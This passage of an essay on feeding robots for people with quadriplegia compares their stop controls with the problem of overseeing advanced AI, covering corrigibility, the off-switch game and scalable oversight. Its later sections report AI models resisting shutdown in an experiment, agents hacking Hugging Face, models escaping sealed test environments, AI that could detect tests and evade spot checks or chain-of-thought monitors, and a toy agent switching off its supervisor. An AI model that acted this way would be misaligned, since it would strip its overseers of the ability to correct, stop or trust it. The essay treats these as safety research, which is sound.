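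The number of users matters as well as the number of hours. Suppose one user in 50 has a kind of spasm that the robot always handles badly. There is about a 51% chance (0.98^33) that none of the 33 users has it, however many hours each of them spends eating.

### Why supervised hours are not clean

When a supervisor stops the arm, nobody finds out whether it would have injured the user. Counting that time as injury-free for an unsupervised robot assumes that it would not have. Suppose staff stop the arm 20 times during a 1,000-hour trial because they fear an injury, and no injury occurs. The 95% upper bound on the supervised robot's injury rate is one in 333 hours. For the robot alone, the bound is one in 159 hours if two of the stops prevented an injury, and one in 34 hours if all 20 did.

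Replaying the recorded movement on a dummy can help determine which of these is closest. If it can't, the assessor should report the range. The assessor should treat straightening a fork the same way as stopping the arm, because every later bite in that meal depended on the fork being straightened.

Policy updates also weaken the evidence, because the hours without incident were recorded before the robot's behavior changed. Between ADA's first and second campus meals, a software patch made the robot 66% faster. At that speed, the arm travels 66% further while the user reacts, and its braking distance is about 2.8 times as long. The first meal is therefore weak evidence of how safe the later ones were.

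Old hours still provide some evidence if most of the robot has stayed the same. An assessor could count each one as a tenth of an hour, for example, so that 10,000 old hours and 1,000 new ones make 2,000 and the bound is one in 667 hours. The assessor has to judge what fraction to use, and should do so before seeing the new results. After each update, engineers should also repeat the fault tests, which take days instead of years.

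### What the law asks

Three EU laws affect who must be able to stop the robot. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. Article 14 sets no reaction time and does not specify whether the overseer may be the person the robot is feeding. On a plain reading, a hand-operated button does not comply if the overseer cannot use their hands.

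Organisations that use a high-risk system must also choose suitable overseers. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this year's amendments still require overseers to have the necessary competence. The Act also mentions training and authority, but not physical ability. These duties do not cover people who use AI for personal purposes, so if someone without a care agency buys their own feeding robot, there may be no one with a legal duty to appoint an overseer.

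The amendments also postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A feeding robot would normally fall under the later date. Before the delay became law, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by the deadline need not comply unless someone significantly modifies them. A robot's exemption could therefore depend on whether retraining its policy counts as a significant modification.

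Some feeding robots may fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk AI. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product needs approval from an outside body, and manufacturers can themselves certify the lowest-risk medical devices, including most wheelchairs. A manufacturer should get advice on this early, because the law firm Paul, Weiss warns that realistic failure modes can also make the AI in a regulated product high-risk.

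The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have clearly visible, quickly accessible emergency stops, and it requires manufacturers to allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina. This assumes that somebody can press the button, but the manufacturer could name the caregiver as the operator and put the button within their reach. How the AI Act will apply to machinery is less clear. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that a provisional deal in May exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both laws, but National Law Review still lists machinery under the August 2028 date, so manufacturers should check the final text.

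The EU Medical Device Regulation covers devices intended to compensate for a disability, which probably includes a feeding arm sold for that purpose. Manufacturers must reduce risks first through design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. They must also consider the physical condition of the intended users to prevent errors in use. This requirement comes closest to addressing the problem, because a manufacturer who lists people with quadriplegia as intended users cannot rely on a button those users cannot press. The regulation does not require an overseer, but if the manufacturer relies on a caregiver to control a risk, ISO 14971, the usual standard for risk management, requires evidence that this works.

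### How much risk a user may accept

Someone who wants the robot now can fairly object that they do not have 33 years to wait for evidence. In the meantime, caregivers go on feeding them, with the risk that a caregiver may rush, offer too large a bite or fail to turn up. Nanavati and colleagues describe how being fed can make people feel self-conscious, pressured or like a burden. ADA's home user called feeding himself "weirdly empowering", although he expected it to take three times as long.

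This is a good argument against comparing the robot with perfect safety. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds the statistical argument that decision-makers can reach incoherent conclusions if they use the 3/n rule for one option and another method for the alternative. Suppose, as an invented example, that caregivers cause one serious event in every 5,000 hours of feeding. A robot with no serious events in 1,000 hours has an upper bound of one in 333 hours, which looks 15 times worse. But a caregiver watched for 1,000 hours would have an 82% chance of causing no serious events, and would then get the same bound.

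The same work warns that pessimism builds up when risks are combined. If none of ten possible failures has occurred in 1,000 hours, adding their separate bounds gives 30 events per 1,000 hours, ten times the bound calculated for all ten together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information because "it is better to be candid than conservative". For a feeding robot, that information would include the fault tests and the force measurements on a dummy as well as the hours without a failure.

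The objection is strongest for supervised use at home. A person who understands the risks should be able to eat with the robot while a caregiver sits nearby, long before anyone has 30,000 hours of data. The objection is weaker when the user is left alone, because a failure that a caregiver would have ended in seconds may last for hours. It also doesn't justify leaving out easy protections, such as a slower final approach or a blunter fork.

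If the robot has caused no injuries in 200 hours, the user should be told this before making the choice, and also told that the record is compatible with a rate as high as one serious injury every 67 hours. They should also know what care the robot will replace. If an insurer or local authority cuts their care hours once the robot arrives, they may end up alone with it without having chosen to be. Agreeing to try the robot should therefore not affect the care a user already receives, and they should be able to return to being fed by a person at any time.

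## The same problem in AI systems whose overseers cannot oversee

A feeding robot acts for someone who may be unable to check its work or stop it in time. Researchers who study advanced AI worry about the more general problem of how a system can safely serve its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, when the principal cannot supervise it. One of their models, with a small change, also shows when a robot should wait for permission.

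### Building a system that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. At a minimum, the system must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as stop buttons, when they break, or at least report the fault
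- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

ADA's watchdog, which stops the arm if the stop button comes unplugged, already does something like the third, and nothing in the robot works against the watchdog. Soares and colleagues are concerned with systems capable enough to plan around a stop button. Almost any goal is harder to achieve after someone turns the system off, so a capable system has an incentive by default to prevent shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

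Rewarding a system for stopping on command can give it a reason to prevent or provoke the command. Suppose it expects 10 points for finishing its task. If stopping on command earns 2 points, it gains by preventing the command. If stopping earns 15, it gains by provoking the command, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues therefore examine exact compensation, under which the system expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the stop button.

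Exact compensation removes both incentives in the simplest case, but the system then has no reason to keep the button working. In one example, a system that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not make the machines obey a stop command if doing so set back its own goals even slightly.

The compensation can also reward self-deception. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a device that presses its own stop button on tails. The compensation depends on the score when the button is not pressed, and the button now stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score rises to 10.

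None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues considered met all their requirements. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. It also describes a disagreement about whether ordinary training will help, which no result has settled so far. One side argues that rewarding deference could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, and the other fears that training could produce systems that protect their own goals.

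Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that stopping a dangerous AI would be as hard as these arguments suggest. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so a system that gives some weight to human preferences has a reason to comply. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which 13 AI models worked through maths problems after learning that a shutdown would interrupt them. The three most capable models, all from 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In later tests by other researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. No serious harm was at stake in the experiment, so it provides little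 evidence about emergencies.

Thorstad recommends making clear requests and giving reasons for them. A user whose only signal is a cheek switch can't give reasons, so an assistive robot has to obey a stop signal without an explanation.

Making a system easy to stop may make it less useful. Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One method that builds on his work trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad points out that such an agent may pass up extra time in which it could have achieved far more. Caution reduces a feeding robot's usefulness much less, because a slower final approach barely lengthens the meal.

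### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot a different reason to accept a stop. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot has three options:

- act immediately and bypass the off switch, which is worth U
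- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is bringing a bite to the user's mouth. With probability 0.9, the moment is right and the action is worth +1. With probability 0.1, the user is about to cough and the action is worth −20.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.
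- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, because a rational human allows the good bite and stops the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot's incentive to wait depends on this uncertainty. If it were certain that the bite was worth +1, waiting and acting would both be worth +1, and it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

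### When the human cannot always reach the switch

The proof assumes that the human can always press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not analyse a human who judges correctly but sometimes can't act, though their model needs only a small change to include one. Let q be the probability that the user's signal gets through in time. If the robot goes ahead unless the user stops it, the good bite always arrives, and the bad one arrives whenever the signal fails:

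0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − q) × (−20) = 2q − 1.1

This is positive only if q is greater than 0.55. If the user is less likely than that to stop a bad bite, the robot should not start.

The robot could instead ask first and move only after the user approves. A failed signal then costs the user a bite but does not hurt them. If approval of a good bite gets through with probability q, asking is worth 0.9q, before counting the effort of answering. In the original game, going ahead unless stopped and waiting for approval come to the same thing, because the human always responds. With an unreliable signal they differ:

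| Chance the signal gets through (q) | Go ahead unless stopped | Move only if approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0 | −1.10 | 0 |

The difference is 1.1 × (1 − q), so asking is better as long as the burden of answering is less than that. At q = 0.8 the limit is 0.22. If answering is tiring enough to put the burden at 0.3, going ahead with the stop available is better, with a value of 0.50 compared with 0.42 for asking. This is one way to decide whether a confirmation before each step is worth the effort.

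The severity of the harm affects only one column. If the bad bite were worth −200, going ahead would require q above 0.955. Asking would still be worth 0.9q, because nothing happens until the user approves.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human with poor judgement, a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. They say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, but that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability". The calculation supports this distinction. Suppose the robot is more confident, so that the bite is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, and acting immediately is worth 0.79. Someone who pressed the switch at random half the time would halve that value, so the robot would do better without the switch. A user with good judgement but an unreliable signal raises it to 0.79 + 0.2q, so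 the switch never makes the result worse, however small q is. A slow or unreliable signal therefore justifies adding other protection, but not taking away the user's stop control.

### What the calculation assumes

The threshold of 0.55 depends on the robot's estimate of the danger. If one bite in five is bad instead of one in ten, q has to exceed 0.8. The robot may also be wrong about what counts as good. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) analyses games in which a programming error gives the system the wrong reward function 10% of the time. The system does not account for this possibility, and the error can lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down.

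A stop also has to be harmless. If stopping a bad bite leaves the fork in the user's mouth and loses 2 points, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.61. An assessor should measure q, the chance that the user signals, separately for the table's stopping and approving columns. It is probably higher for approving, when the arm is waiting at a distance, than for stopping, when something is going wrong and the user may be in the middle of a cough.

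*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the original result can fail if the game lasts more than one round, the human is not fully rational, or giving feedback takes effort. All three conditions hold when a robot feeds a tired user a 30-bite meal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and finds that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot should do, but someone would still have to estimate them for the user.

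Newer models include the costs. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses between acting and asking, and the off-switch game is a special case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) derives a simple rule for an AI that sees a warning sign. It should ask if

b × (harm avoided − cost of overseeing) > cost of asking

where b is the probability that the human knows something that makes the action harmful. With b = 0.1, a harm of 20 and an overseeing cost of 1, asking pays if it costs less than 1.9. For a user who answers by eye tracker, both costs are higher, so the robot should save its questions for larger risks.

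The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI helps someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code works on. Code that matches the system earns 3 points on the old one and 5 on the new one. Code for the new system crashes the old one and loses 5 points, while code for the old system fails on the new one and loses 1 point.

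If the AI always waits for permission, the human does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which earns an average of 1 point. If the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. An AI that serves a perfectly rational human may therefore do best by sometimes acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

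Neither a feeding robot nor its user has all the information. The user knows that a cough is coming, while the robot may detect that its elbow is resting on the user's numb thigh, so the arm should stop if either detects trouble. In the file example, the AI skips the question only when the worst result is mild. The same rule is sensible for deciding which of a robot's confirmations to remove.

### Overseers who can act but cannot judge

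A user with quadriplegia can usually tell when a feeding robot is offering a bite at a bad moment but may be unable to stop it. People who oversee advanced AI may have the opposite problem, because they can refuse to release a system or turn off a server but may not know when they should.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this kind of problem *scalable oversight*. It suggests, for example, that people might evaluate only a small share of a system's decisions, or give rough hints about its decisions as a whole. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes two difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some work, such as complex code, is hard to evaluate regardless of budget. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's.

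Testing an oversight method is difficult when nobody knows the right answers. One approach, called *sandwiching*, uses a task on which the AI is better than the supervisors but worse than experts. The supervisors use the method to try to get good work out of the AI, and the experts then check the results. This works only while some experts are still better than the AI.

The earlier numbers show why a better switch would not help these overseers. Suppose the signal always gets through, but the overseer judges each action correctly only with probability j. The expected value is

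0.9 × j + 0.1 × (1 − j) × (−20) = 2.9j − 2

This is positive only if j exceeds about 0.69. An overseer who is right 60% of the time loses an average of 0.26 per action, so refusing every action would be better. The feeding robot's user needs a better interface or a slower robot, while the AI overseer needs help with judging, or a system that does less until someone can judge it.

Neither group fits its description perfectly, because a user cannot judge pressure they do not feel, and software agents can act faster than any person can intervene.

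### How the two problems resemble each other

Developers of both kinds of system can build human supervision into a training method without noticing how much the method depends on it. Many language models learn through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. This relies on raters who can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that when raters see only part of the situation, training can teach a model to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

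A rater who misses an error approves it by default, much as a user who can't signal appears to approve a bad approach when a robot learns from inaction. The remedy suggested for the robot should help here too. Developers could record whether the rater was able to check each answer and treat answers that nobody could check as missing data.

Supervisors can also lose a way of monitoring that they relied on. Many recent AI models work through problems in a written *chain of thought*, which developers monitor for signs of trouble. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor this reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes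 largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. It also says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

The two findings are compatible. A robot can make fewer mistakes than the previous version and still leave the user less able to catch the ones that remain, because its arm blocks more of the user's view. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

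Both kinds of system also need a safe default for when they are told to stop or nobody answers. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" should mean for an AI that is constructing a building. If it drops control of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days. A software agent moving a hospital's records to a new database has the same difficulty. Its designers could have it ask for approval only at points where it can safely wait, as a feeding robot waits with its fork away from the user's face.

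### Substitute supervisors with interests of their own

When the people in charge of an AI system cannot check it well enough, they can ask outside specialists to help. Like the caregivers and remote operators who supervise a robot for its user, these specialists may depend on someone whose interests differ from those of the people they protect.

One example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to the report's conclusions. This outside scrutiny was useful, but OpenAI had to let the investigators in. According to The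 Decoder, METR says a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour back to its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess is lopsided, and that evaluators may have conflicts of interest.

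Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

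Anthropic has also given six METR researchers access close to that of its employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, though a bank cannot send its regulator away.

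OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice but argues that the terms give the evaluators much less than the promised employee-level access. The projects are short, the evaluators may speak only to certain staff, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

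OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks earlier. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

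An assessor of a home robot would ask who can dismiss the substitute supervisor, who decides what they see and who can edit their records. OpenAI largely controls all three for its evaluators. Anthropic's terms for METR are better on access and records, although Anthropic could still end the arrangement. The written terms also don't show how either company will react to a damaging finding.

### How the two problems differ

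Designers can limit a robot's force regardless of what its policy does. A weak motor, a blunt fork and a breakaway utensil protect the user without anyone having to judge the situation, and an assessor can measure the resulting force in newtons on a dummy. The harm that code or advice could do has no comparable unit. Developers can restrict a software agent's access to accounts and networks, but these barriers are usually software too, and they have failed. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off.

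A capable AI might also work against its overseer, which would make passed tests weaker evidence. A feeding robot makes mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so a long run of passed tests is also evidence about ordinary meals. If an AI could recognise a test and behave differently, passing would show only how it behaves in tests. Spot checks have the same weakness. A reviewer who examines a tenth of a system's work finds about a tenth of its accidental errors, but may find none of its deliberate ones if the system can predict which work will be checked.

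The two cases also differ in why supervision is difficult. Nobody chose the user's spinal injury, though a better switch can reduce its effect on supervision. Some of the difficulty of overseeing AI systems is avoidable, because developers choose how quickly to train more capable systems and whether to use designs that are harder to monitor.

Mistakes with a feeding robot are usually local. If one robot hurts its user, the manufacturer can stop the others, find the fault and learn from it. The AI researchers are most concerned about a failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

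### Guardians, fiduciaries and assistants

Law has long dealt with people who depend on someone they cannot check. A trustee may look after a baby's inheritance, and few clients can tell whether their lawyer's advice is good. Trustees and lawyers are *fiduciaries*, who must act for the other person's benefit, avoid conflicts of interest and make no secret profit. Trustees must also keep accounts. Since a baby can't read them, a court can examine them on the baby's behalf and remove the trustee if necessary.

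A similar duty would suit the company behind an assistive robot. The user can judge each bite but cannot see how the company uses recordings of their meals or why it changed the policy. A duty of loyalty would forbid the company from prolonging meals just to collect more training data.

*Guardianship* goes further, because a guardian makes decisions for another person. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy for an adult who lacks the capacity to make certain decisions, and a public office supervises the deputy. Most users of a feeding robot can make their own decisions, so guardianship is the wrong model for them. The UN committee on disability rights has urged governments to replace guardianship with support even for people who need help making decisions. A better model for the robot is a personal assistant whom the disabled person directs.

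People who oversee an AI system but cannot judge its work are more like the lawyer's client. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their robot to an employee whose contract cannot cover every situation, because nobody can specify the right reward for every state in advance. Fiduciary duties fill similar gaps in human relationships, but they work partly because lawyers and trustees can lose money, a licence or their freedom, and because a court can understand what they did. An AI system has no money, licence or freedom to lose, so the legal duty would have to fall on the company that builds or runs it.

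Loyalty also requires knowing who the principal is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a developer, a deploying organisation, an operator and a user may all have claims on the same system, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of values. It also distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. A submissive feeding robot, for example, would stop feeding its user if a relative told it to stop as a punishment.

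Some researchers hope that AI systems could learn to care for people who cannot control them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tests a small version of this idea, named after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A simulated "child" learns to respond to requests for care from a "mother" who supervises it, but it can also switch her off to stop her interrupting its own rewards. In the training setting, the child earns more reward by switching her off whenever the reward for caring is less than about 82% of the reward for its own activity. Learned care alone did not protect the mother. This toy model suggests that care should supplement a stop control instead of replacing it.

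### Objections to the comparison

Comparing people with quadriplegia to a humanity that has lost control of AI could insult them, because it can make disability look like a catastrophe and disabled people look helpless. The users described here have chosen their own food, corrected robots and helped to design them. They are independent in the independent living movement's sense, because they direct their own help. Someone who has lost control of an AI system lacks that independence, even if they can walk and press buttons.

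The comparison uses disabled users as an example of people who cannot supervise, so it could also mislead policymakers into thinking that somebody else should decide for these users. The calculation with q gives the opposite result, because a person with good judgement and an unreliable signal should always keep their stop control. *Human Control* (2023) takes a similar view of AI in general, defining a form of corrigibility that preserves human autonomy as well as preventing harm.

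A further objection is that people ordinarily depend on others they cannot check, as airline passengers depend on a pilot and patients under anaesthetic depend on a surgeon. This is true, and it makes the comparison less insulting, because disabled users are not the only people who depend on others in this way. But passengers and patients can rely on training standards, accident investigations and courts that took decades to develop. Users of learned assistive robots have only some of these protections, and overseers of advanced AI have fewer still.

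The comparison is therefore safest when limited to particular mechanisms, such as what silence means or who can edit the supervisor's records. It does not show that the two groups of people are alike. People with quadriplegia also have practical knowledge AI researchers could use, since many have spent years directing physically stronger helpers and checking work they cannot do themselves.
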